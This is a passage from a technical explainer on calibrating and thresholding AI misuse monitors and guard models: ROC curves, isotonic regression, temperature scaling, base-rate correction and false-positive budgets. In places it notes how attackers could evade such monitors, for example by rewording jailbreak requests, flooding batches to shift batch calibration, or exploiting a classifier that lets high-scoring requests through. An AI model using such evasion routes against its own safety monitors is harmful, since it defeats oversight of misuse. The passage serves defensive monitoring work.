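| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Treat the scores as probabilities and apply the costs | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Flag a share of items that depends on the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranked the items better, but its scores were poor probabilities, so it did worse under both rules that relied on their values and better under the rule that used only their order. Rescaling the scores with any increasing function does not affect that rule, because the same items stay in the top 5%. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) accordingly describes the ROC curve and AUROC as measures of a classifier's "potential" predictive ability. The operator still has to find a threshold that achieves it.

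### Real sharpness needs more information

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) define sharpness as how concentrated a forecaster's predictions are. For example, a forecast of 19 to 21 degrees is sharper than one of 10 to 30. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible "subject to calibration", meaning they must still match what happens.

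They illustrated this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each time, the computer drew a number μ, representing the current state of the weather, and then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ. An expert who knew μ forecast exactly that curve. Another forecaster knew only the long-run record and gave one wider curve every time. Both passed the standard check of calibration. The expert's forecasts were sharper because they used μ, and the other forecaster could not have matched them by narrowing the curve. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) state this limit in *Probabilistic Forecasting* when they say the forecaster should maximise sharpness "on the basis of the available information set".

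A monitor that gave every exchange a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated in the invented service but useless. The classifier in the running example does better because, on an average day, 58 harmful exchanges have a true probability of harm of at least 0.5, given their scores. With the better classifier from the previous section, whose d′ is 4 instead of 3, the number would be 381. Real sharpness like this comes from features of the text that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Squaring the first classifier's odds leaves the number at 58 and makes the scores misleading, since only 75% of the exchanges that score 0.9 after sharpening are harmful.

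### What the result depends on

The proof is short, but a real monitor can break its conditions in several ways:

- The function must be strictly increasing, so that different scores stay different.
- The threshold must move with the scores.
- Each decision must depend on a single score. If a monitor averages the scores of two classifiers, sharpening them first can change which exchanges have the highest average.
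- Every exchange must go through the same function.
- Any comparison of the old scores with the new ones must use the same traffic, since different traffic can change the curve by itself.

Some changes that look like a simple rescaling, such as lowering the temperature, can reorder texts because the new score depends on more than the old one. Granite Guardian, for example, adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "yes". Suppose one text gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4, "yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.5, for a total score of 0.50. Another gives "Yes" 0.49 and "No" 0.51, for a score of 0.49. At half the temperature, the scores become about 0.40 and 0.48, so the two texts change places. This happens because temperature acts on each spelling separately, before the addition. Sharpening the total instead would keep the order.

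### Ties from saturation, rounding and coarse ratings

Sharpening can make decisions worse if it turns different scores into equal ones, which can happen because computers store numbers with limited precision. In bfloat16, a format common in language models, there is no number between about 0.996 and 1, so probabilities of 0.999 and 0.999999 both become 1, and no threshold can separate the two exchanges that received them.

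Suppose this happened to every exchange in the running example with a raw score of 2 or more. The highest usable threshold would flag 2.3% of harmless traffic and 84% of harmful traffic. An operator who could accept an FPR of only 0.1% would have to flag about 4.4% of the tied exchanges at random, and would catch 3.7% of harmful traffic instead of 46%. The AUROC would fall only slightly, from 0.983 to 0.976. A developer can avoid most of this loss by storing the log-odds in a sufficiently precise format, because log-odds have no ceiling at 1 and keep the scores in the same order.

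Rounding causes a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. If the service rounds its true probabilities to two decimal places, everything below 0.005 becomes 0.00, and the service can no longer apply the best cut-off of 0.001. The best remaining choice is to flag everything that rounds to 0.01 or more, which raises the daily cost from 349,000 to 448,000. If the service squares the odds before rounding, far more scores round to 0.00, and the lowest daily cost it can reach is 755,000. Sharpening is therefore harmless if the scores keep their full precision, but it can greatly increase the cost if they are then rounded.

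Language models that rate exchanges on a short scale produce ties from the start. Suppose a model rates each exchange from 1 to 5, and the ratings change at raw scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An operator who minimises cost would flag ratings of 3 and above, for a daily cost of 386,000, only 11% more than with the full scores. But an operator with an FPR limit of 0.1% could flag only ratings of 5, which lowers the TPR to 16%, because flagging both 4 and 5 gives an FPR of 0.13%.

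The operator can recover most of the difference by flagging every 5 and a random 73% of the 4s. This uses exactly the full 0.1% and gives a TPR of 41%, compared with 46% for the full scores. Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, prove that this kind of random flagging can reach any point on the straight line between two operating points. The drawback is that two users who send the same request may get different treatment, and someone whose request fails may try again.

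Tied scores can also distort the test results. If a program draws the ROC curve one item at a time, the classifier looks better than it is when harmful items come first within each group of ties, and worse when harmless items come first. Provost and Fawcett's procedure adds a point only after counting all the items with the same score, which gives a straight line midway between the two extremes.

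### Different rescalings for different groups

Developers sometimes adjust scores separately for each language or topic. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) examines this type of correction for demographic groups. The correction is strictly increasing within each group, so each group's ROC curve stays the same. The overall curve for all groups combined can change, because the correction may change how members of different groups rank against each other. With one kind of correction, the overall curve stays the same if harmful items have the same raw score distribution in every group, and harmless items do too, because the correction is then the same function for every group.

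Suppose the traffic in the running example is split evenly between two languages, and the classifier works equally well in both. A developer then adds 1 to every raw score in the second language. If the operator sets one threshold for both languages to keep the overall FPR at 0.1%, the TPR falls from 46% to 37%. Harmless users of the second language also get nearly 40 times as many false alarms as those of the first.

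Conversely, if the classifier had originally given the second language scores that were 1 too high, subtracting 1 would have raised the TPR from 37% to 46%. Separate thresholds for the two languages would have the same effect without changing any scores. So rescaling scores separately for each group can improve decisions, but only if the developer knows how scores relate to harm in each group, which requires labelled examples in every language.

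### Scores that put exchanges in the wrong order

Keeping the order of the scores helps only if the order is right. The previous section described a classifier that gives its highest scores mostly to security students who paste in attack code. The table illustrates this example with invented numbers, for a classifier with four levels and the same daily traffic as before.

| Level | Harmless per day | Harmful per day | Likelihood ratio |
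|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | 60,000 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 500 | 625 |
| 2 | 150,000 | 300 | 20 |
| 1 | 9,781,000 | 160 | 0.16 |

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the required likelihood ratio is still 10. The best policy is therefore to flag levels 2 and 3 and let level 4 through, which gives a daily loss of 358,000. The best ordinary threshold flags levels 2, 3 and 4 and gives a daily loss of 378,000.

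The difference is much larger if the operator may flag only 8,000 harmless exchanges a day. With an ordinary threshold, the operator reaches that limit by flagging a random selection of level 4 exchanges, which catches about 5 harmful ones. Flagging level 3 exchanges instead catches 500 harmful ones.

Replacing each score with its likelihood ratio, which Gong calls the likelihood transformation, puts the levels in the right order. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this gives the highest TPR that these scores allow at any FPR. Gong proves that it also gives the best possible value of every measure that improves when TPR rises or FPR falls. The invariance result doesn't apply here because the transformation isn't an increasing function of the score. When the likelihood ratio already rises with the score, as in the running example, the transformation only rescales the scores and doesn't change the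 best decisions.

An operator can check for this problem by looking at the shape of the ROC curve. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that three conditions are equivalent: the curve never bends upwards, the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises, and the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. If the curve does bend upwards, some higher scores indicate a lower probability of harm than some lower scores. They quote medical researchers who consider it "irrational" to base decisions directly on such a score.

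Whether a dent in the ROC curve matters depends on where it is. Hughes-Oliver describes a hypothetical classifier that is nearly perfect at high thresholds but worse than chance at very low ones. The problem appears only at false-positive rates above about 75%, which an operator would rarely accept. For a misuse monitor, the damaging dents are at the far left of the curve, where the false-positive rate is lowest.

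### The ROC convex hull and isotonic regression

An operator can repair part of a dent without reversing the order of any scores. In the four-level example, lowering the threshold one level at a time gives these operating points:

| Levels flagged | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.60% | 4% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.68% | 54% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 2.18% | 84% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

A string stretched over these points from above would touch every point except the one for level 4 alone, which lies far below it. The string's path is the ROC convex hull.

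Provost and Fawcett prove that, for any costs and any base rate, the hull contains an operating point with the lowest expected cost. On a graph of TPR against FPR, all points with the same cost lie on a straight line whose slope is the required likelihood ratio. Lines closer to the top left represent lower costs, and the last point such a line touches as it moves in that direction is always on the hull. The operator can therefore ignore the point for level 4 alone, whatever the costs are.

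The method also works with several classifiers. Provost and Fawcett draw all the classifiers' curves on one graph and take the hull of the whole set. One classifier may be best at low false-positive rates and another at high ones, while a third may never be best. An operator who doesn't yet know the costs can keep the classifiers that touch the hull and discard the rest. If reviewers can handle only a fixed number of flags, the hull also contains the operating point, or the random choice between two points, that finds the most harm for that number.

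Isotonic regression, a standard calibration method, produces the same hull. It takes a set of labelled items and finds the non-decreasing function of the score that best fits the labels. The usual algorithm sorts the items by score and gives each one its label as a starting value, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Wherever a group of items has a higher average than the group with the next-highest scores, the algorithm merges the two and gives every item the combined average. It stops when the averages never fall as the score rises.

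In the four-level example, 5.9% of the exchanges at level 3 are harmful but only 0.07% of those at level 4. The algorithm merges the two levels and gives both a score of about 0.008, the share of harmful exchanges in the combined group. *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007) showed that this procedure is equivalent to the convex hull method. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) formally proves that the ROC curve after isotonic regression is the convex hull of the original curve.

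Isotonic regression can raise the AUROC on the data used to fit it because it creates ties only between scores whose order was wrong or made no difference. A strictly increasing function can never raise the AUROC. In an example from Gneiting and Vogel with 12 items and 7 different scores, merging replaces the scores with 4 probabilities (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and raises the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.81.

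But isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so it recovers less than the likelihood transformation does. If the operator can flag up to 8,000 harmless exchanges, flagging a random selection from the merged levels 3 and 4 would catch about 64 harmful ones, compared with 5 from an ordinary threshold and 500 from flagging level 3 alone.

The more cautious method is often wiser, because an apparent dent may be due to chance. Gneiting and Vogel note that ROC curves drawn from real data usually have dents. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) attributes them to having too few cases at some rating levels, and merges neighbouring levels until the dents disappear. A test set for a misuse monitor might contain only 100 harmful exchanges. The hypothetical four-level classifier would put about four of them at level 4, which is very little evidence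 for letting through everything it rates most dangerous.

Berta and colleagues tested the risk on a public dataset by comparing isotonic regression with a method that also sorted scores into groups but let the averages rise and fall freely. As the number of groups grew, the unrestricted method fitted the data it was trained on more closely but did worse on new data. Isotonic regression stopped merging and splitting at about the point where it did best on new data.

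Even with enough examples to be sure of the dent, a developer who lets level 4 through risks attackers discovering that a request will pass if it looks dangerous enough. It is usually better to give the classifier more context, such as the rest of the conversation, so that it can tell the students from the attackers.

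## What probability calibration is, how it is done and when it helps

Calibration adjusts a classifier's scores to match how often exchanges are harmful, so that one in 1,000 of the exchanges that score 0.001 is harmful. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms can then set the best cut-off, about 0.001, without looking at any scores. Calibrating scores with an increasing function cannot improve the best decisions a monitor can reach, so calibration mostly helps operators find those decisions and compare scores from different sources.

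### Measuring calibration

A misuse classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that its score can take,

P(harmful | score = p) = p

Much of the research uses a weaker definition. Under the one in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Confidence here means the probability of the label the classifier chose, so a harm score of 0.05 counts as a prediction of "harmless" with a confidence of 0.95. Suppose a classifier gives a harm score of 0.05 to 90 texts, all of them harmless, and a score of 0.95 to 10 texts, only 5 of them harmful. It has made 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.95, and 95 are correct. It is perfectly calibrated by the weaker definition, but half its warnings are wrong. A misuse monitor needs classwise calibration, which looks at the probability of each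 label separately. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes this from the weaker version, which it calls "confidence calibration".

A finite test set can't show the share of harmful items at every exact score, so researchers group scores into ranges, or bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of harmful items in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high. The diagram doesn't show how many items each bin contains.

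The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and share, weighted by the number of items in each bin. Take an invented test set of 1,000 exchanges:

| Range of scores | Exchanges | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 400 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

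ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.103

The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, here 0.17. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) counts an ECE above 10% as poor, so this classifier would narrowly count as poorly calibrated.

ECE takes no account of how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, so lower is better. If every item in a bin has the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

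Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gaps. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between each bin's share of harmful items and the overall share. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share, so it depends only on the test set. In the example, 41% of all exchanges are harmful, and the formula gives 0.014 − 0.109 + 0.242 = 0.147. Replacing each score with its bin's share of harmful exchanges would remove only the calibration error of 0.014. Raising the resolution would require a classifier that better separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

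### Why a tiny average error can hide bad scores

The ECE over all traffic can look excellent even when a monitor's high scores are badly wrong, because nearly all traffic to the invented service is harmless and a score near 0 is nearly right for it. Suppose a monitor scores every exchange above the raw threshold of 3.09 as 0.9 and everything else as 0. Only 4.4% of the exchanges scored 0.9 are harmful, so those scores are about twenty times too high. But they make up only about one exchange in 1,000, so the ECE over all traffic is 0.095%.

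The Brier score is also tiny, at 0.0009, but it is worse than the 0.0001 achieved by a monitor that gives every exchange the base rate of 0.0001 and so doesn't distinguish between exchanges.

Researchers often compute the expected calibration error (ECE) by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 15 equal bins. In the running example, all but about 1,400 of the day's 10 million exchanges have a true probability of harm in the lowest bin. The best cut-off, 0.001, is well inside that bin, so the ECE can't show whether scores just above the cut-off correspond to a different rate of harm from those just below. An operator should measure calibration on the flagged exchanges separately and use bins that narrow towards zero, with edges at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and so on.

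### How the calibration methods work

Most calibration methods are easiest to follow in log-odds. If p is the classifier's score, its log-odds are z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. The sigmoid function σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature:

new score = σ(z / T)

The developer runs the classifier on labelled examples that it did not train on and chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave the correct label, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. A temperature above 1 pulls the scores towards 0.5. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in a fraction of a second, using about ten steps of a standard search.

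Fitting the temperature T can go wrong if the labelled set is small and the classifier gets every example right. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the log loss then keeps falling as T approaches 0, so the method pushes every score to 0 or 1. A simple precaution is to require T to be at least 1.

Platt scaling adds a second number:

new score = σ(a × z + b)

The developer fits a and b to labelled examples in the same way, and can use the classifier's raw output in place of z. In the running example, the exact calibration of the raw score x is σ(3x − 13.71), so Platt scaling could calibrate this classifier perfectly.

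Isotonic regression, the merging procedure from the previous section, assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. This flexibility can make it calibrate less well than a simpler method. On one image classifier with 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.5% to 5.0% with isotonic regression, but to 1.3% with temperature scaling, which adjusts only one number.

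Contextual calibration needs no labels. The developer gives the guard model an empty text, such as a single space or "N/A", and records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". An empty text contains no harm, so the method treats any preference for one answer as a bias that comes from the instructions and the model. For each real text, the developer divides the two probabilities by those for the empty text and rescales them to add up to 1. This subtracts the log-odds of the empty text, z₀:

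new score = σ(z − z₀)

Batch calibration estimates the bias from real texts instead. The developer runs the guard model on a batch of unlabelled texts, averages the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" over the batch, and divides each text's probabilities by these averages. This subtracts z_B, the log-odds of the average score, from each text's log-odds.

### Which methods change the decisions

Many guard models flag a text when "unsafe" is more probable than "safe", which is a threshold of 0.5. If the threshold stays at 0.5, some methods change which texts the monitor flags:

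| Method | New log-odds | Original score that becomes 0.5 | ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z / T | 0.5 | Same |
| Platt scaling | a × z + b | σ(−b / a) | Same if a is positive |
| Contextual calibration | z − z₀ | Score of the empty text | Same |
| Batch calibration | z − z_B | Average score of the batch | Same within a batch |
| Isotonic regression | Set by each group's share of harm | Depends on the groups | Becomes its convex hull on the fitting data |

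Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, which leaves log-odds of 0 unchanged, so it never changes a decision at a threshold of 0.5. Platt scaling replaces the log-odds z with a × z + b, and the added constant b moves the point where they cross 0. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, for example, an original score of 0.88 becomes 0.5, and the monitor stops flagging original scores between 0.5 and 0.88. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method that is linear in the log-odds and never changes the chosen label. With two classes, this is because a × z + b has to be 0 when z is 0, so b must be 0.

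Temperature scaling therefore can't remove a constant bias. A classifier trained on half harmful and half harmless examples might give 0.5 to an exchange whose probability of harm in the invented service is 0.0001, and no temperature will change that score. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that the average predictions after temperature scaling differed systematically from the true shares of each class, even on test images from the same source as the data used to fit the temperature.

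With two classes, every method in the table except isotonic regression applies one strictly increasing function to the score (as long as Platt's a is positive), so it leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The curve stays the same only if every text gets the same correction. If an operator recalculates the batch average every hour, the same request can get different scores at different times. An attacker who sent enough harmful requests at once would raise the average and lower the score of each of them.

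Batch calibration can also undo good calibration. If the scores in the invented service are already the true probabilities of harm, their average is the base rate, and dividing by it leaves the likelihood ratio. The new scores are what the probabilities of harm would be if half the traffic were harmful. A monitor that still flagged at 0.5 would flag every exchange with a raw score of 1.5 or more, including 668,000 harmless ones a day.

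### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve public benchmarks. Six of the models could judge users' requests, and all nine could judge replies. The average expected calibration error (ECE) for requests ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. For replies, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on the HarmBench requests, all of which are harmful.

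Six of the nine models were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard mostly gave their chosen label a probability of more than 90%, whether or not it was right. The three Llama Guard models tended to be overconfident that a request was safe. For example, on WildGuard's test requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.4% of harmless requests but missed 34.9% of harmful ones.

Guo and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why neural networks in general are overconfident. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can lower its log loss further only by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss on the test data, even while its test error kept falling from 29% to 27%.

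Liu and colleagues then tested six models on requests that use jailbreaks to disguise a harmful aim. The models' ECE was between 34.9% and 69.3% when they judged the requests and between 12.1% and 30.8% when they judged the replies, and each model had a lower ECE on replies. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because jailbreaks change the wording of requests more than the wording of replies. This explanation fits how jailbreaks work, but the study did not test it directly.

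They also point out that WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% on the jailbroken requests despite an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines precision and TPR). Overconfidence cannot explain both figures, because an F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and a model's confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than its error rate. Either WildGuard was underconfident on many of these requests, or Liu and colleagues used different labels for the two measures.

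They tried three of the methods on the ordinary benchmarks. Averaging their results over the guard models gives these values of ECE:

| Task | No calibration | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests (six models) | 21.1% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| Replies (nine models) | 21.3% | 19.8% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for requests because it lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) of five of the six models. The ECE of the sixth, WildGuard, rose from 14.4% to 24.1%, enough to cancel the gains of the other five.

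The formula helps to explain these mixed results. Llama Guard 2 gave a single space a 98.9% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by about 90 and turns a score of 0.05 into 0.83. This lowered its ECE from 30.3% to 14.8% on the HarmBench requests, where harm is common, but raised it from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI's data, where 69% of the items are safe. Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave a space only a 29.4% probability of being safe, so the correction lowers its scores, and its ECE rose on HarmBench and fell on OpenAI's data. Much of the apparent improvement in calibration therefore comes from a shift in scores that happens to suit the benchmark's share of harm. In real traffic, where harm is rare, multiplying the odds by 90 would usually be a mistake.

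Batch calibration has a similar weakness. It compares each text with the batch average, so even when every text is harmful, those that score below average drop below 0.5. It raised Llama Guard 3's ECE on the HarmBench requests from 8.8% to 23.3%.

Temperature scaling did little partly because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. When they instead fitted the temperature on 100 examples from the same collection as the test requests, Llama Guard's ECE fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the XSTest temperature lowered it only to 26.0%. An ECE of 19.9% is still poor, and batch calibration reached 19.7% on the same requests without any labels.

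### Guard models and general-purpose models compared

An operator can also prompt an ordinary language model to act as the classifier. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu compared four guard models with six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on about 1,400 items. The items came from seven safety benchmarks, and half were harmful. The comparison below leaves out one benchmark about everyday morality, which guard models aren't meant to judge.

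| Classifier | FPR | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

All four guard models had a lower ECE and raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had many more misses. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so it misses much of the content labeled harmful in the benchmarks. WildGuard and Aegis beat the average on both kinds of error, but each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

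The general-purpose models differed greatly. Over all seven benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. OLMo had almost the lowest ECE of the six models, so an operator who chose by ECE might have picked it despite its high miss rate. These models are also fairly old and small. GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu ran for reference, flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones.

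All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Temperature scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, far more than Liu and colleagues achieved. Hu fitted the temperatures on half of the same pool of items that he tested on. Llama 3.1's ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8%, but it still flagged 85% of harmless items because temperature scaling did not change any decisions at the 0.5 threshold.

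Hu concludes that the choice of model sets the balance between false alarms and misses, which is true if every model keeps its default threshold. An operator can also change the balance by moving the threshold, so a model that flags too much at 0.5 might do well at 0.95. That depends on how well the model ranks the items, which the error rates at 0.5 don't show.

### What an operator gains from calibrated scores

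The most direct benefit of calibration is that the operator can calculate the cut-off from the cost rule. If the operator starts passing flagged traffic to a weaker model instead of refusing it, and a miss becomes as bad as 10,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, the cut-off drops from about 0.001 to about 0.0001. Without calibration, the operator would have to find the new cut-off by comparing how different thresholds perform on labelled traffic.

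The scores have to be accurate near the cut-off for this to work, and very low probabilities are hard to check. If 10,000 exchanges each have a true probability of 0.001 of being harmful, about 10 will be harmful on average, but chance could easily make it 6 or 14. A reviewer would have to label all 10,000 to get even this rough estimate.

Calibration also makes scores comparable across categories. Suppose a service has one classifier for spam and another for biological weapons. A spam message has a 0.5 probability of being harmful, and missing it would be as bad as 10 false alarms. A biology question has a probability of only 0.002, but missing it would be as bad as 10,000 false alarms. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected harm of 5 for the spam and 20 for the biology question, so a reviewer should open the biology question first. With uncalibrated scores, the two products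 would not be comparable. Calibrated probabilities in a queue also add up to the number of harmful exchanges reviewers should expect to find, which helps with staffing.

Within a single category, reviewers can work from the highest score down without calibration, since only the order matters. Hu tested a related policy in which a person reviews the half of the items the model is least confident about. For Qwen2.5 32B, the error rate was 13.6% over all items and 4.4% on the half that was not reviewed. For OLMo, the drop was smaller, from 32.2% to 24.7%, because OLMo was often confident when it was wrong.

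A better-calibrated score can rank cases less accurately. Hu also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. For all six models, this stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probability of the chosen answer but was worse at picking out mistakes. An operator who switched to stated confidence to improve calibration would send reviewers a less useful queue.

### Correcting for a new base rate

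Developers often train and calibrate classifiers on data in which half the exchanges are harmful, because harmful exchanges are too rare in real traffic to learn from. The resulting scores are far too high for real traffic, but the operator can correct them with Bayes' rule.

Let π be the share of harmful items in the calibration data and p the calibrated score there. Let π′ be the share in real traffic and p′ the probability the operator wants. In both places, the odds of harm are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds of the base rate. If the text has the same likelihood ratio in both, dividing its odds in real traffic by its odds in the calibration data removes that ratio, which leaves

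p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

With balanced calibration data, the old base rate has odds of 1. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99, and the new base rate of one in 10,000 has odds of 1/9,999. The corrected odds are 99 / 9,999, or about 0.0099, so an exchange that scored 0.99 has about a 1% probability of being harmful.

| Score on balanced data | Probability of harm at 1 in 10,000 |
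|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

In log-odds, the correction subtracts 9.21 from every score. This is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b calculated from the two base rates, so it requires no new labels.

Correcting scores for a different base rate does not remove existing miscalibration. If an overconfident guard model gives 0.99 to exchanges that are harmful only 90% of the time on balanced data, and about 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful in deployment, the corrected score will be 1% when the true figure is 0.09%. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) reports this problem with an image classifier, whose scores had to be rescaled as well as shifted because they were miscalibrated to begin with.

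An operator who doesn't know the new base rate can estimate it from unlabelled traffic. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* describes a method for this that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. The operator starts with the training data's base rate as the estimate, corrects every score in the new traffic for the current estimate, and takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate. Repeating the last two steps until the estimate stops changing gives the base rate that best explains the scores.

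For example, a classifier might give only two scores on balanced data, 0.9 and 0.1, with 90% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones getting the high score. If 20% of new traffic is harmful, 26% of that traffic will get the high score. The estimate of the harmful share starts at 50%, moves to 31%, 24%, 22% and 21%, and settles at 20%. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (October 2026) still uses the method as a baseline. In its simulation with exactly calibrated scores, the estimate was almost as accurate as counting the true labels, as long as the right label was among those the system considered.

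Both the correction and the estimate assume that harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same in the new traffic as in the old, and that only their proportions have changed. Researchers call this label shift. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) reports an example that met this assumption, in which the correction brought the reliability diagram almost back to the diagonal and estimated base rates worked nearly as well as the true ones.

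When harm is rare, even a slight failure of the assumption can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the two-score classifier gives the high score to 11% of harmless exchanges instead of 10%, perhaps because a university has set an assignment on computer security. The method counts the extra high scores as evidence of harm and estimates a base rate of 1.26%, more than a hundred times the true rate. For a misuse monitor, it is safer to have people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged exchanges, or to calculate with several plausible base rates.

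### When attacks change the probabilities

Attackers can change the probability of harm that corresponds to a given score, even if the classifier stays the same. In the running example, an exchange with a raw score of 4 has a 15% probability of being harmful. If attackers reword their requests so that the mean score of harmful exchanges falls from 3 to 2, that probability falls to 4%. If they instead keep their wording and send ten times as many requests, it rises to 64%. In both cases, the share of harmless traffic that scores 4 or more stays at 0.003%. An operator could therefore decide that the probability of harm is too unstable to be worth estimating, and work only with false-positive rates. The jump in ECE that Liu and colleagues measured under jailbreaks supports this view.

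A stable false-positive rate doesn't mean the threshold is still right. When harmful requests become ten times as common, the best threshold falls from 2.27 to 1.50, and an operator who holds that rate at 1.2% will miss harm that was worth catching. The operator can't detect this without an estimate of how common harmful requests are. Outdated probabilities don't always lead to bad decisions, though. When attackers reword their requests, the old probabilities become badly wrong, but the best threshold barely moves, from 2.27 to 2.15.

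Calibrated probabilities are more trustworthy when an operator learns about new attacks quickly. A service that removes spam sees thousands of confirmed cases a week, so it can recalibrate often and set its threshold by weighing the harm of missed spam against the harm of removing legitimate messages. A monitor for biological weapons may never see a confirmed case, so its developers have to calibrate on attacks invented by testers, and the resulting probabilities reflect those attacks more than real ones. For that monitor, a limit on false alarms is a sounder basis for the threshold, and the calibrated score is mainly useful for deciding which flags a reviewer should open first.

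## Setting a threshold from a false-positive budget

A monitor for biological weapons may never see a confirmed case, but its operator sees plenty of harmless traffic. Many operators therefore set the threshold from harmless traffic alone. They decide what share of it they are willing to flag, which is the false-positive budget, and then take three steps:

1. Run the classifier on a large sample of harmless exchanges.
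2. Set the threshold so that the budgeted share of the sample scores at or above it.
3. Run the classifier on collections of harmful exchanges and record the TPR at that threshold.

With a budget of 0.1% and a sample of 100,000, the threshold is the 100th-highest score. This is the 99.9% quantile, or in general the (1 − budget) quantile. In the running example, a very large sample would give a threshold of 3.09 and a TPR of 46%. Cunningham and colleagues chose the thresholds of Constitutional Classifiers++ in a similar way.

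The harmful collections do not affect the threshold. If the TPR is too low, the operator has to find a better classifier or accept more false alarms.

### Why operators budget false alarms

Berlin (2026) argues in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* that the false-positive rate is the one thing an operator can measure well. Harmless traffic is plentiful and changes slowly, while attackers keep changing their methods. Precision is much less certain because it depends on a small number of flagged exchanges and on what attackers are doing at the time.

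Cisco, the networking company where Berlin works, adds a commercial reason. Its customers build their own procedures around a detector, so a customer who chose a setting that blocks about one request in 1,000 doesn't want an update to raise that to one in 200.

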